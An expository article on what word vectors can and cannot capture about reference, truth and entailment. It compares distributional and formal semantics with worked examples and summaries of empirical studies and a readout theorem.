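# The limits of distributional semantics: reference, truth and entailment in word vectors

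## How word vectors and formal semantics each describe meaning

Distributional semantics is an approach to meaning in linguistics and computer science. It represents a word by a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the contexts in which the word occurs in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings end up with similar vectors, and a computer can produce these vectors for a whole vocabulary without a dictionary. Formal semantics, which comes from logic and philosophy, describes meaning through the things that words apply to and the circumstances in which sentences are true. According to *Formal Distributional Semantics* (Boleda and Herbelot, 2016), the two approaches developed in parallel in the 1960s and 1970s. The logician Richard Montague was working out how to treat words like "every" while Karen Spärck Jones and colleagues were building vector-based descriptions of vocabulary.

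Word vectors can show that "dog" is closer in meaning to "cat" than to "wealth". It is much less clear whether they can show which things are dogs, whether "Every dog is asleep" is true, or that a dog must be an animal. Formal semanticists designed their framework to handle such questions of reference, truth and entailment, though it also has gaps.

Large language models also contain word vectors. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, describes the vectors at the bottom of a language model as, in effect, its lexicon. The layers above them do much more, so a limit of word vectors is not necessarily a limit of language models, and a language model's abilities are weak evidence about what its word vectors contain.

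### The distributional hypothesis

Word vectors are based on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Textbooks usually credit it to two 1950s linguists, the American Zellig Harris and the Briton J. R. Firth, who meant rather different things by it.

Harris wanted to study language from its patterns alone, without first appealing to meaning. In an example of his that Brunila and LaViolette (2022) retell in *What company do words keep?*, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost the same surroundings, while "oculist" and "lawyer" share only some of theirs. The more two words' surroundings overlap, the closer their meanings are. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, quotes Harris's claim that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution." This claim is about how much words differ from each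 other, and Sahlgren concludes that the meaning in question is differential rather than referential. Harris also knew that the correlation has exceptions. For example, "pole" and "Pole" can both follow "I bumped into a", though one means a post and the other a person from Poland.

Firth's often-quoted slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from Firth (1957), in *Studies in Linguistic Analysis*. The passage is about the word "ass", which habitually occurs with "you silly" and "don't be such an". A page later, Firth observes that ordinary English sentences describe cows, but not tigresses, as giving milk, so the neighbours of the two words already distinguish them. But Firth took this to be only part of a word's meaning. The rest lay in what he called the context of situation, which includes who is speaking, what they are doing, which objects are around them and what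 effect the words have. Brunila and LaViolette argue that computational linguists later cited Firth and Harris together in support of a narrow, text-only notion of meaning. In practice, the field quotes Firth's slogan but uses a method closer to Harris's.

Sahlgren calls the distributional hypothesis "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation", because it specifies neither which contexts to look at nor which differences of meaning they reflect. On Boleda's account, similarity of meaning produces similarity of use, and researchers reason from the use back to the meaning. That is a sound way to gather evidence about meaning, but it does not make distribution and meaning the same thing.

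### A vector space for four words

Building word vectors by hand starts with a corpus (a collection of text). For each occurrence of a word, we note the words within, say, four places on either side. Suppose this yields a million pairs of a word and a neighbour. The counts below are invented to keep the arithmetic in whole numbers.

| | the | vet | tail | zoo | all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
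| dog | 50 | 32 | 16 | 1 | 1,000 |
| cat | 50 | 16 | 32 | 2 | 1,000 |
| lion | 25 | 1 | 8 | 16 | 500 |
| animal | 50 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1,000 |
| all words | 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each row is already a vector, but a poor one. The largest number in every row belongs to "the", which occurs near everything and so distinguishes nothing. The usual remedy is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word *w* and a context word *c* occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

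PMI(*w*, *c*) = log₂ ( P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) × P(*c*)) )

By chance, "dog" and "vet" would occur together 1,000 × 2,000 / 1,000,000 = 2 times. They occur together 32 times, 16 times as often, so their PMI is log₂ 16 = 4. "Dog" and "the" occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, so their PMI is 0. "Dog" and "zoo" occur together once, half as often as expected, so their PMI is log₂ ½ = −1.

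Negative values like that last one are hard to trust. If two words each make up a millionth of the text, chance predicts that they meet once in a million million pairs, and only an enormous corpus could show that they meet less often still. Researchers therefore tend to replace negative values with zero and call the result positive PMI:

PPMI(*w*, *c*) = max( PMI(*w*, *c*), 0 )

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, add a psychological excuse for the shortcut: people readily connect Canada with snow, but struggle to think of things that Canada is notably unconnected with. With the contexts in the order "the", "vet", "tail", "zoo", the four words become:

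- dog = (0, 4, 3, 0)
- cat = (0, 3, 4, 0)
- lion = (0, 0, 3, 4)
- animal = (0, 2, 2, 1)

To compare two vectors, multiply them entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both. The sum of products is the dot product. The division matters because frequent words have longer vectors and would otherwise look similar to everything. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

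cos(**v**, **w**) = (**v** · **w**) / (|**v**| |**w**|)

The vectors for "dog", "cat" and "lion" all have length 5, so the cosine of "dog" and "cat" is (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96, and the cosine of "dog" and "lion" is (3×3) / 25 = 0.36. On the raw counts, the two cosines are 0.93 and 0.75, because the counts for "the" make all the words look similar.

Real counts show the same pattern. *Embeddings*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), gives counts from Wikipedia in which "information" occurs near "data" 3,982 times and "strawberry" near "sugar" only 19 times. An earlier draft of the chapter, *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2024), calculates the PPMI for both pairs as if a table of four words and five contexts were the entire corpus. The frequent pair scores 0.09 and the rare pair 5.51. A full-size vector of this kind has between 10,000 and 50,000 entries,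 nearly all zero.

Vectors built with a narrow context window tend to place words that could replace each other close together, while a wide window groups words on the same topic. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a window of two words on either side, the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, such as "Sunnydale". With five words on either side, they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

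Since the early 2010s researchers have mostly obtained word vectors by training them. In word2vec, a program by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues, the skip-gram method begins by giving every word a random vector, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. It then works through the text. When "jam" occurs near "apricot", the method nudges the vectors of the two words so that their dot product rises; for a few words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy", it nudges them so that the dot product with "apricot" falls. (Strictly, each word has two vectors, one for its role as the word in focus and one for its role as context.) This looks unlike counting, but Levy and Goldberg showed that it comes to nearly the same thing. If the vectors are long enough to fit every pair, training is at its optimum when

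**w** · **c** = PMI(*w*, *c*) − log *k*

where *k* is the number of random words drawn for each real neighbour. Shorter vectors can only approximate these values, and skip-gram gives priority to getting the frequent pairs right. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, started from the counts openly and fitted vectors whose dot products approximate the logarithm of how often words co-occur. In both methods the text affects the outcome only through co-occurrence counts. Training compresses and smooths the table, often very usefully, but it has no further source of information about dogs.

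All of these vectors are static, so "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. Contextual vectors, such as those from the neural network BERT, differ for each occurrence of a word because the network computes them from the surrounding sentence. According to Boleda, the newer networks have largely overcome the one-vector-per-word problem and combine words into phrases and sentences much better than older methods did.

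Static vectors model similarity well. They reproduce people's judgements that "cord" is like "string" and unlike "smile", and they match the finding that people respond faster to "doctor" just after reading "hospital".

### A model with four animals

A formal semanticist starts with the things the same words apply to. In logic, a model is a set of entities and a specification of which predicates hold of which entities. The following model has four named animals.

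| Word | Extension |
|---|---|
| dog | Rex, Bella |
| cat | Tibby |
| lion | Elsa |
| animal | Rex, Bella, Tibby, Elsa |
| asleep | Rex, Bella |

The extension of a word, also called its denotation, is the set of things it applies to in the situation. Given the extensions, evaluating a sentence is mechanical. "Every" requires one set to lie inside another, so "Every dog is asleep" is true if every member of the extension of "dog" is also in the extension of "asleep". The only dogs are Rex and Bella, and both are asleep, so the sentence is true. "A" requires only that two sets overlap, so "A cat is asleep" is true if at least one entity is in the extensions of both "cat" and "asleep". No entity is in both, so the sentence is false.

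A word's extension cannot be its whole meaning, because "dog" and "asleep" have the same extension in this model but different meanings. If Bella wakes up and Tibby falls asleep, "dog" still applies to Rex and Bella, but "asleep" now applies to Rex and Tibby. The intension of a word is the function that gives its extension in every possible situation. "Dog" and "asleep" have different intensions because their extensions differ in this second situation.

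Sentences work the same way. The truth conditions of a sentence are what a situation must be like for the sentence to be true in it, and we can write them as a function from situations to truth values. "Every dog is asleep" is true in the first situation and false in the second. Emerson (2020) explains in *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* that, on this view, someone who understands a language knows how to evaluate its sentences as true or false in any situation. You can understand "Every dog is asleep" without knowing whether it is true tonight.

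In formal semantics, one sentence entails another when the second is true in every situation in which the first is true. "A dog is asleep" entails "An animal is asleep" because any sleeping dog is a sleeping animal. It does not entail "Every dog is asleep", because one dog can be asleep while another is awake. The corresponding relation between words is called lexical entailment. "Dog" entails "animal" because the extension of "dog" lies inside that of "animal" in every situation. Logicians cannot check every situation one by one, so in practice they derive entailments with rules of proof.

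### What each framework lacks

The definition of a model does not guarantee that the set of dogs falls inside the set of animals in every situation. In a model where Rex belongs to "dog" but not to "animal", and only Rex is asleep, "A dog is asleep" is true and "An animal is asleep" is false, so the first sentence no longer entails the second.

To get it back, the semanticist must exclude such models by adding the rule that, for every *x*, if *x* is a dog, then *x* is an animal. Logicians call such a rule a meaning postulate. Introductory teaching uses these rules too. Inkpen's (2021) course slides, *Vector Semantics & Embeddings*, give the meaning of "dog" as the symbol DOG and then state that every DOG is a MAMMAL. The rule is correct, but somebody who already knew about dogs had to write it. "Cat" and "lion" need rules too, as do the facts that no dog is a cat, no dog is a lion and no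 cat is a lion.

Even then the theory contains very little about dogs. If "dog" and "cat" are swapped throughout the postulates just listed, the postulates stay the same: both words fall under "animal", and each excludes the other and "lion". The postulates therefore don't distinguish dogs from cats. Jurafsky and Martin retell a joke by the semanticist Barbara Partee on this point, in which the answer to "What's the meaning of life?" is LIFE′, the same word in capitals with a logician's prime mark. One could add postulates about barking and purring, but each would introduce more unanalysed symbols, and some differences don't suit the format well. Boleda and Herbelot give the example of "man", "chap", "lad", "guy" and "dude", which all apply to male humans but differ in tone, region and the age they suggest. The vector space they examine reflects such differences without anyone having to write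 them in: the nearest neighbours of "lad" include "scouser", "lass" and "youngster", while those of "dude" include "dorky" and "woah".

The vector space has different gaps. If Bella wakes up again, "Every dog is asleep" changes from true to false, but the vector for "dog" is still (0, 4, 3, 0). The table of counts has no row for Bella. It could have one if people wrote about her, but Emerson notes that most entities never appear in text. The space also contains no truth values. The cosine of 0.96 between "dog" and "cat" is not true or false of any situation, and the cosine of "dog" and "animal", 0.93, is the same in either order, although "dog" entails "animal" and not the reverse. Boleda and Herbelot distinguish generic knowledge, such as that postdocs do research and are seldom wealthy, which vectors capture well, from facts about a particular situation, such as whether it contains one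 postdoc or two. They report that systems that use similarity to decide entailment make elementary mistakes, such as taking a tall postdoc and a short postdoc for the same person because the two phrases have similar vectors.

Boleda and Herbelot conclude that the two frameworks have complementary strengths and that researchers should try to combine them. This seems right, but it doesn't explain how the combination would work, and they concede that neither distributional semantics nor its proposed union with logic is yet a full theory of meaning. A word has one static vector for a whole corpus, but its extension depends on the situation, and neither framework provides a procedure for getting from one to the other.

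This raises three questions about word vectors. On reference, can anything computed from the vector for "dog" pick out Rex and Bella and leave out Tibby? On truth, can the vectors for "every", "dog" and "asleep" combine into something that is true of the first situation and false of the second? On entailment, can comparing the vectors for "dog" and "animal" show that every dog is an animal, without anyone stipulating it? The answers could differ, since someone could learn that all dogs are animals without being able to recognise a single dog. However, a procedure that gave the extension of every word in every possible situation would also settle lexical entailment.

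## What a word's vector reveals about the things it names

A vector that could pick out the things a word applies to would have to contain some facts about them. Checking for those facts is easier than testing whether it can do so. Country names are a convenient first test because each names a single thing, newspapers mention them often, and databases already list the facts.

### Facts about countries and cities

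In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) tried to predict facts about 260 countries and 1,645 cities from their word2vec vectors. Each vector had 1,000 numbers and came from a news corpus of about 100 billion words. The facts came from Freebase, a public database that listed such things as a country's latitude, fertility rate and membership of international organisations. For every attribute, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. They coded yes-or-no attributes such as World Bank membership as 1 or 0, and rescaled numeric attributes such as population to fit the same range. They kept a fifth of the places out of training and tuning, then used the classifiers to predict every attribute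 of those places from the vector alone.

For numeric attributes, the error was the distance between the predicted value and the country's true place in a ranking of all the countries. Guessing the average every time missed by 35 per cent of the list. Predictions from the vectors missed by 22 per cent for countries and 25 per cent for cities. Even a classifier that received the Freebase attributes as input, and only had to learn to copy them, missed by 14 per cent for countries and 21 per cent for cities. On yes-or-no attributes of countries, always giving the more common answer was 86 per cent accurate, and using the vectors raised accuracy to 90 per cent. The gain looks small because most of the answers are "no". The F-score, which measures how well a classifier finds the "yes" cases and ignores correct "no" answers, rose from 0.13 to 0.51.

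Some attributes did far better than others:

| Attribute of a country | Error from vectors | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| latitude and longitude | 7% | 30% |
| GDP per head | 11% | 27% |
| telephone calling code | 12% | 27% |
| total GDP | 22% | 34% |
| population | 25% | 42% |
| ISO country number | 26% | 23% |
| date founded | 46% | 41% |

The researchers explain the pattern mainly by what they call contextual support, or how consistently the words around a name reflect the attribute. People write differently about rich and poor countries, so GDP per head affects much of the text. Total GDP affects less of it, since India's is large and Luxembourg's small, but few sentences about either country reflect that. Calling codes look arbitrary but follow geography (those beginning with 2 are in Africa, for example), whereas ISO numbers follow roughly alphabetical order. For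 founding dates, the problem was instead a shortage of training examples.

A sentence stating that Spain's ISO number is 724 would hardly help the classifier. The vector for "Spain" adds together all the contexts in which the word occurs, and "724" would be one neighbour among many thousands, with nothing to mark it as the value of a particular attribute. In a database or a logical formula, by contrast, one statement is enough to record a fact. For the same reason, the vectors need not preserve arithmetic relations between attributes. Population and GDP per head determine total GDP, but the classifier predicts the three with quite different accuracy.

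A trained classifier can recover location much better than plain similarity does. Cosines between city vectors correlate with real distances at only 0.45, while distances computed from the classifier's predicted latitudes and longitudes correlate at 0.88. The classifier wrongly placed Nauru and French Polynesia in the Indian Ocean, where the Seychelles and Mauritius are, apparently because it had learned to associate beautiful islands with that region.

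The same thing happens when the fact to predict is another entity. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2017), in *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, trained a small neural network to take a country's vector and a relation such as "capital" and output a vector close to that of the right city. The nearest name was Dhaka for Nepal, Riyadh for Qatar and Quito for Venezuela. All three are capitals of other countries in about the right part of the world. Across seven domains, from animals to people, the network scored a mean reciprocal rank of 0.22 (the score is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second), against 0.06 for a baseline that ignored the entity. Relations with many right answers were especially hard. For the administrative divisions of the United States, the output of a network of this kind tends towards the average of all the states' vectors,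 which need not resemble any one state's vector. Some one-to-one relations failed too, such as a country's former currency. Texts express this relation through constructions like "used to pay with", which a method loses if it treats neighbouring words as an unordered collection.

### How many cats have fur

A common noun such as "cat" applies to many things, so we can ask how many of them have a given feature, such as fur. Herbelot and Vecchi (2015), in *Building a shared world*, tried to predict the answer from word vectors. They started from the McRae norms, a dataset in which 725 people listed features of 541 concepts. Three annotators judged whether all, most, some, few or no instances of a concept had each of its listed features, and the researchers converted these judgements to 1, 0.95, 0.35, 0.05 and 0. In their illustration, "horse" becomes a vector with 1 for being a mammal, 0.95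 for having four legs, 0.35 for being brown and 0 for being scaly.

These numbers describe overlaps between sets, so they are much closer to formal semantics than co-occurrence counts are. Herbelot and Vecchi fitted a linear map from word vectors to these numbers on 400 concepts and tested it on the other 141. The predictions correlated with the annotators' judgements at 0.35, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. The annotators' judgements correlated with each other at 0.62. On a second dataset, in which each of 72 animals was judged on each of 54 features, the correlation between predictions and judgements was 0.64. When they trained on both datasets, the correlation for the animals in the McRae norms rose from 0.42 to 0.67, about as high as the agreement between annotators. The correlation for other concepts stayed at 0.35.

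However, some features are true of nearly every animal and others of almost none, so a method can score well without using any information about the particular animal. Dernoncourt (2016), in *Mapping distributional to model-theoretic semantic spaces*, tested this by predicting each feature's most common value in the training data for every concept. On the McRae norms this scored 0.52, well above the vectors' 0.35. On the animal data it scored 0.55, against 0.57 for word2vec vectors averaged over 1,000 random splits into training and test concepts. The vectors do contain some relevant information, because replacing them with random numbers lowered the animal score to 0.42 and the McRae score to 0.09. But most of the high correlation on animals comes from how common each feature is, not from information about particular animals, and the human-level figure of 0.67 is open to the same doubt.

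Herbelot and Vecchi also converted the predicted numbers back into quantifiers. For the 75 animal pairs whose correct quantifier was "all", the system produced "all" 3 times and "most" 56 times. Its output included the claim that most ravens are birds. This is partly because the scoring penalised false generalisations heavily and the researchers set their thresholds accordingly. Still, "all" and "most" differ by only 0.05 on their scale, but "Tibby is a raven" entails "Tibby is a bird" only if all ravens are birds.

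### What people leave unsaid

Firth remarked that English sentences describe cows, but not tigresses, as giving milk. This is good evidence of how people use the two words, but it is misleading about the animals, because tigresses give milk too. How often people mention something is a poor guide to how often it is true, a problem researchers call reporting bias. Writers seldom state what their readers already know, and a vector computed from their texts can reflect only what they mention.

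Word vectors should therefore do worst on attributes that anyone can see. *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models* (2018) reports that text-based vectors predict social and cognitive attributes of words quite accurately, but are less likely to encode perceptual, sensorimotor, spatial and temporal ones. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reviews research with similar findings: such vectors capture much encyclopaedic and functional information but tend to miss "more obvious or concrete aspects" of meaning. The review also describes an opposing view, that people write from perceptual experience and so their texts contain enough of it. The country experiments give this view some support, since latitude and longitude were the best-predicted attributes. But a country's location affects its news, trade and wars, so texts probably contain more indirect evidence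 of it than of a visible detail such as the colour of a hatchet handle.

Reporting bias also affects the tests. People who list features of a concept skip obvious ones, just as writers do. The McRae norms don't list having a tail as a feature of "bear". In the version that Herbelot and Vecchi used, the entry for "hatchet" includes being an axe but not having a blade, which is listed for "axe". They entered every unlisted feature as 0, so their map sometimes placed a word closer to a similar concept's entry than to its own, as when it placed "alligator" near "crocodile".

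Similarity between words can fill some of these gaps. The entry for "bear" did not list a tail, but the map predicted one, presumably because animals with similar vectors have tails. The same kind of generalisation also led it to predict, wrongly, that houseflies hibernate and that cottages are worn on the feet.

### Proper names

Similar words are better evidence of the class of thing a word names than of the individual it names. If a word's vector resembles those of composers' names, that is decent evidence that the word names a composer, but no evidence about which one. In *Instances and Concepts in Distributional Space*, Boleda, Gupta and Padó (2017) compared names like "Mozart" (instances) with nouns like "composer" (concepts). They took 7,106 correct pairs of a name and a noun from WordNet, a database that links nouns to more general nouns and to some famous examples.

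Names and nouns occupy rather different parts of the space. The average cosine between a name and its nearest neighbouring name is 0.53, but between a name and the noun that describes it, the average is only 0.11. Searching for the nearest noun is therefore a bad way to find the noun that describes "Mozart". A logistic regression over both vectors does much better, with an F-score of 0.79 when the alternatives were pairs such as "Mozart" and "garden". It scored 0.98 at telling which word of a pair was the name, though a rule that looked only for capital letters scored 1.00.

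One could run such a classifier over every name in the space and treat the names it accepts for "composer" as the word's approximate extension. This would be a real but limited answer to the question about reference, because the classifier makes mistakes. It accepted Franz Kafka as a statesman, presumably because discussions of his novels often mention bureaucracy. It accepted "Einstein" as a river, because Albert Einstein's son Hans was an expert on sedimentation and the name's vector combines the contexts of both men.

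The Einstein case arises because a vector belongs to a string of letters. "Washington" has one vector for the president, the city and whatever else shares the name. Conversely, one person can have several names, each with its own vector. Mark Twain was the pen name of Samuel Clemens, so in formal semantics the two names have the same extension, and anything true of Mark Twain is true of Samuel Clemens. But "Mark Twain" will tend to occur near the titles of novels and "Samuel Clemens" in accounts of a boyhood in Missouri, so their counts, and hence their vectors, will differ. Their cosine would probably be high, as it would be for two novelists who were friends. A high cosine therefore doesn't show that two names refer to the same person. For practical reasons, Boleda and colleagues counted only explicit uses of a name, so Abraham Lincoln's vector excludes every "he" and every "the 16th president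 of the United States".

Most individuals have no vector. The method needs many sentences about a thing under a stable name, so it works for what Boleda and colleagues call public entities, such as Vancouver, but not for "my neighbor Michael Smith" or "the bird I saw today". Gupta and colleagues raise the same difficulty with Amur, a neighbour's dog in Novosibirsk. They had a database to train on for countries, but it is unclear where anyone would find training data about Amur. Their method also does not cover descriptions like "this dog".

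### The condition for reading off truth values exactly

If every entity had a vector, it would be a mathematical question which predicates could be recovered from those vectors. In *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations* (September 2026), Quigley answers this question for readouts, which are fixed maps, one for each predicate, that turn an entity's vector into the predicate's truth value for that entity.

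The truth values go into a truth matrix **T**, with a row for each predicate and a column for each entity. For the four animals introduced earlier, with both dogs asleep, it is:

| | Rex | Bella | Tibby | Elsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| lion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| asleep | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The entities' vectors form the columns of a second matrix, **H**. If each vector has *d* numbers, **H** has *d* rows, each listing one coordinate for all the entities. A linear readout for a predicate *P* is a list of weights **w** whose dot product with an entity's vector is exactly 1 if *P* is true of that entity and exactly 0 if it is false. Quigley represents truth as the pair (1, 0) and falsity as (0, 1), so that the same fixed matrices for "not" and "and" can act on the output of every readout. The second number of each pair is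 1 minus the first, so producing it linearly requires that some linear readout of **H** also give the row of ones, written **1**.

Applying weights to the coordinates amounts to adding up multiples of the rows of **H**. The rows one can make in this way are the row space of **H**, and no linear readout can output anything else. Exact readouts for all the predicates therefore exist if and only if

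row(**H**) ⊇ row[**T**; **1**]

where [**T**; **1**] is the truth matrix with the row of ones added. The smallest possible *d* is the rank of [**T**; **1**], the number of its rows that remain after removing those one can build from the others. In the animal example the rank is 3, because "asleep" repeats "dog", while "animal" is both the sum of "dog", "cat" and "lion" and the row of ones. An affine readout, which may add a constant after applying the weights, needs one dimension fewer.

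If Bella wakes up, the row for "asleep" becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), the rank rises to 4, and the four animals need four dimensions. In general, *n* entities need *n* dimensions for every possible predicate to have an exact readout. Fewer dimensions can be enough only because a language has words for very few of the possible sets. With the minimum number of dimensions, two entities have the same vector exactly when no predicate in the lexicon distinguishes them, so "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" would have to share a vector.

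The condition has an equivalent form: if the entities' vectors satisfy a linear equation, their truth values must satisfy it too. Quigley illustrates this with four entities and the predicates "write" and "published". Suppose that the entities are people with the following truth values:

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| write | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| published | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| row of ones | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

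These three rows are independent, so the rank is 3, one less than the number of people. The simplest exact space uses the columns themselves as vectors: Ada is (1, 1, 1), Ben (1, 0, 1), Cleo (0, 1, 1) and Dan (0, 0, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) read off "write" and (0, 1, 0) read off "published". Subtracting Ben from Ada gives (0, 1, 0), and so does subtracting Dan from Cleo:

**h**(Ada) − **h**(Ben) = **h**(Cleo) − **h**(Dan)

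The four people are the corners of a parallelogram. Every other exact space with three dimensions is a linear transformation of this one and satisfies the same equation. Researchers have found approximate parallelograms in trained word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out near "queen". Quigley does not claim that these follow from the theorem. Trained vectors are not exact, so their analogies have to be explained by co-occurrence statistics.

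The parallelogram also means that no linear readout can exactly capture a predicate true only of Ada, such as "published writer". By the equation, any linear readout's value for Ada is its value for Ben plus its value for Cleo minus its value for Dan, so if those three are 0, Ada's is too. One can still evaluate the sentence "Ada writes and Ada is published" by reading off its two halves separately and combining them with the fixed matrix for "and". A threshold can also single out Ada. The first two coordinates add up to 2 for Ada, 1 for Ben and Cleo, and 0 for Dan, so a cutoff of 1.5 separates her from the others.

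Relations can require more dimensions. Quigley reads them with a bilinear map, which takes two vectors and returns a truth value, and proves that reading "is the same thing as" exactly requires as many dimensions as there are entities. The same is true of any strict ranking of all the entities, such as by age if no two are equally old.

### What GloVe and word2vec contain

Whether existing vectors meet the condition is a separate question, and one could measure three different things: whether a cut separates the true cases from the false ones, whether an exact affine readout exists, and how much error the best affine readout leaves. If four words lie at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, and a predicate is true of the last two, a cut at 2.5 separates the cases perfectly. But no straight-line formula yields exactly 0, 0, 1 and 1. The closest yields −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. Quigley's defect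 is the size of the remaining error divided by the size of the error of the best constant guess. It is 0 for an exact readout and 1 for one that is no better than a constant guess. In this example it is 0.45, even though the cut separates the cases perfectly.

Both measures fit the readout to every word in the list, so they don't show how well it would predict a new word. To test this, in each of five rounds Quigley fitted readouts to four fifths of the words and predicted the rest. One result is a numerical error, scaled so that guessing the average scores 1. The other is the AUC of a probe, the probability that it scores a random word for which the predicate is true above a random word for which it is false.

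The vectors were 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors, and the truth values came from the McRae norms and WordNet. In the McRae norms, a feature counted as true of a word if at least five participants had listed it. In WordNet, the predicates were hypernyms, so "city" would be true of the nouns listed under it. Affine readouts for these lexicons needed at most 165 dimensions, so 300 were always enough.

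| | McRae, GloVe | McRae, word2vec | WordNet, GloVe | WordNet, word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| words | 532 | 531 | 6,271 | 5,257 |
| predicates | 76 | 76 | 171 | 143 |
| exact affine readouts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| median defect | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| smallest defect | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| separable predicates | 76 | 76 | 159 | 136 |
| median error on new words | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
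| median AUC on new words | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The row of zeros is less damning than it looks, because exactness means satisfying an equation, and vectors that weren't designed to satisfy it almost never will. The defects are more informative, but only when compared with those of random vectors, which by Quigley's formula are about 0.66 on the McRae norms and 0.97 or 0.98 on WordNet. GloVe and word2vec are modestly closer to exactness than random vectors. The better scores on the McRae norms are due in large part to having 300 dimensions for only about 530 words.

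Separability also has to be compared with what random vectors achieve. Random vectors separated every McRae predicate too, so the real vectors' success there is not evidence that they capture meaning. On WordNet, random vectors separated 87 and 80 predicates, against 159 and 136 for the real vectors, which is good evidence that the real ones group nouns by kind. Separation with a threshold would be enough to pick out a predicate's extension among the words the readout was fitted to. Separability can disagree with the other measures in either direction. "Urban area" is separable in GloVe despite a defect of 0.68, whereas "district", one of the two predicates that GloVe predicts best for new words, is not separable.

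An AUC of 0.95 can still leave many errors when a predicate is true of very few words, as many of these are. If a predicate is true of 30 nouns out of 6,271, an AUC of 0.95 means that an average of about 310 non-members rank above each member. The vectors indicate roughly what sort of thing a word stands for, but they are much less reliable for identifying exactly which words a predicate is true of. More flexible readouts made little difference. A small neural network reduced the median WordNet error to 0.77 and 0.75, and its AUC was no higher than the simple probe's.

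The errors vary across predicates as one would expect from reporting bias. On the McRae norms, the median error on new words was 0.65 and 0.71 for taxonomic predicates, such as being a musical instrument, but 0.87 and 0.90 for attributes, with colour and size the worst. Some of the error may come from the labels, though, because Quigley counts a feature as false if too few participants listed it. Features that participants omitted, like the bear's tail, are therefore marked false in the truth matrix, and a readout that correctly gave the bear a tail would count as wrong.

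### Retraining the vectors

Since 300 dimensions are enough, one can try to build vectors that satisfy the condition. Quigley trained new vectors with two weighted goals, to allow a linear reconstruction of the original GloVe or word2vec vectors and to allow affine readouts of the truth matrix. With all the weight on truth, the readouts were exact to within rounding error at every size tested that met the theoretical minimum. For the McRae norms, those sizes were 80 dimensions and up, and the minimum is 76 for GloVe and 75 for the slightly smaller word2vec lexicon used in training.

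At 300 dimensions, the best vectors with exact linear readouts keep 99.2 per cent of GloVe's variance and 98.5 per cent of word2vec's on the McRae norms. On WordNet, which has more predicates and ten times as many words, they keep 82.5 and 79.5 per cent. Similarity and truth values can therefore share one space, but the amount of variance lost depends on the lexicon.

But Quigley's training supplied the truth value of every predicate for every word, so the exact vectors store a table of values given in advance, much like the meaning postulates a semanticist writes by hand. The experiment did not test whether the vectors help with words outside that table. It does establish that a lack of dimensions is not why GloVe and word2vec fall short. The cause could still be the training objective, the corpus or the labels, and the experiments do not separate them. Quigley proposes replacing the pretrained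 vectors with raw corpus statistics to test whether co-occurrence alone could produce exact readouts, and expects that it would not.

### Words in place of entities

All of Quigley's measurements use words as the entities. Quigley acknowledges that a vocabulary differs from a set of entities, and treats each word as the name of one entity. The theorem holds whatever the columns stand for, but the meaning of the measurements depends on that choice. The column for "dog" stands for dogs in general rather than a particular dog, so a 1 for "animal" records that dogs are animals, a fact about lexical entailment. A 1 for "has a tail" records that at least five people thought of it, which hides the difference between "all" and "most" that Herbelot and Vecchi were careful to preserve. "Bat" has a single column that combines the features of the animal and the sports equipment.

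The AUC of 0.95 is therefore evidence of how well vectors sort kinds of things. A test of reference needs individuals rather than kinds, each with its own vector and truth values. The country experiment by Gupta and colleagues comes closest, since it used famous individuals and had a database to train on. Its F-score on yes-or-no attributes was 0.51.

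## Similarity, opposites and the direction of entailment

The obvious test for lexical entailment, accepting it whenever the cosine of two word vectors is high enough, cannot work, whatever the corpus or training method. Cosine ignores the order of the words, so a test that accepts "every dog is an animal" must also accept "every animal is a dog". Lexical entailment might otherwise seem easier for word vectors than reference, because it relates kinds of things rather than individuals, and vectors sort kinds fairly well.

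Entailment is also transitive. If every spaniel is a dog and every dog is an animal, then every spaniel is an animal. Cosine similarity is not transitive. In the four-word space from earlier, the cosine is 0.67 for "lion" and "animal", 0.93 for "animal" and "dog", and 0.36 for "lion" and "dog". A cutoff of 0.6 would link "lion" to "animal" and "animal" to "dog", but not "lion" to "dog".

Roller, Kiela and Nickel (2018), in *Hearst Patterns Revisited*, tested whether measures could detect the direction of entailment. They used pairs of a noun and its hypernym from BLESS, a dataset of 200 concrete nouns and their relations to other words. A measure was right about a pair only if it scored "a dog is an animal" above "an animal is a dog", so random guessing would be right half the time. Cosine was right 0 per cent of the time because it is symmetric and gives both orders the same score.

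### Neighbours that exclude each other

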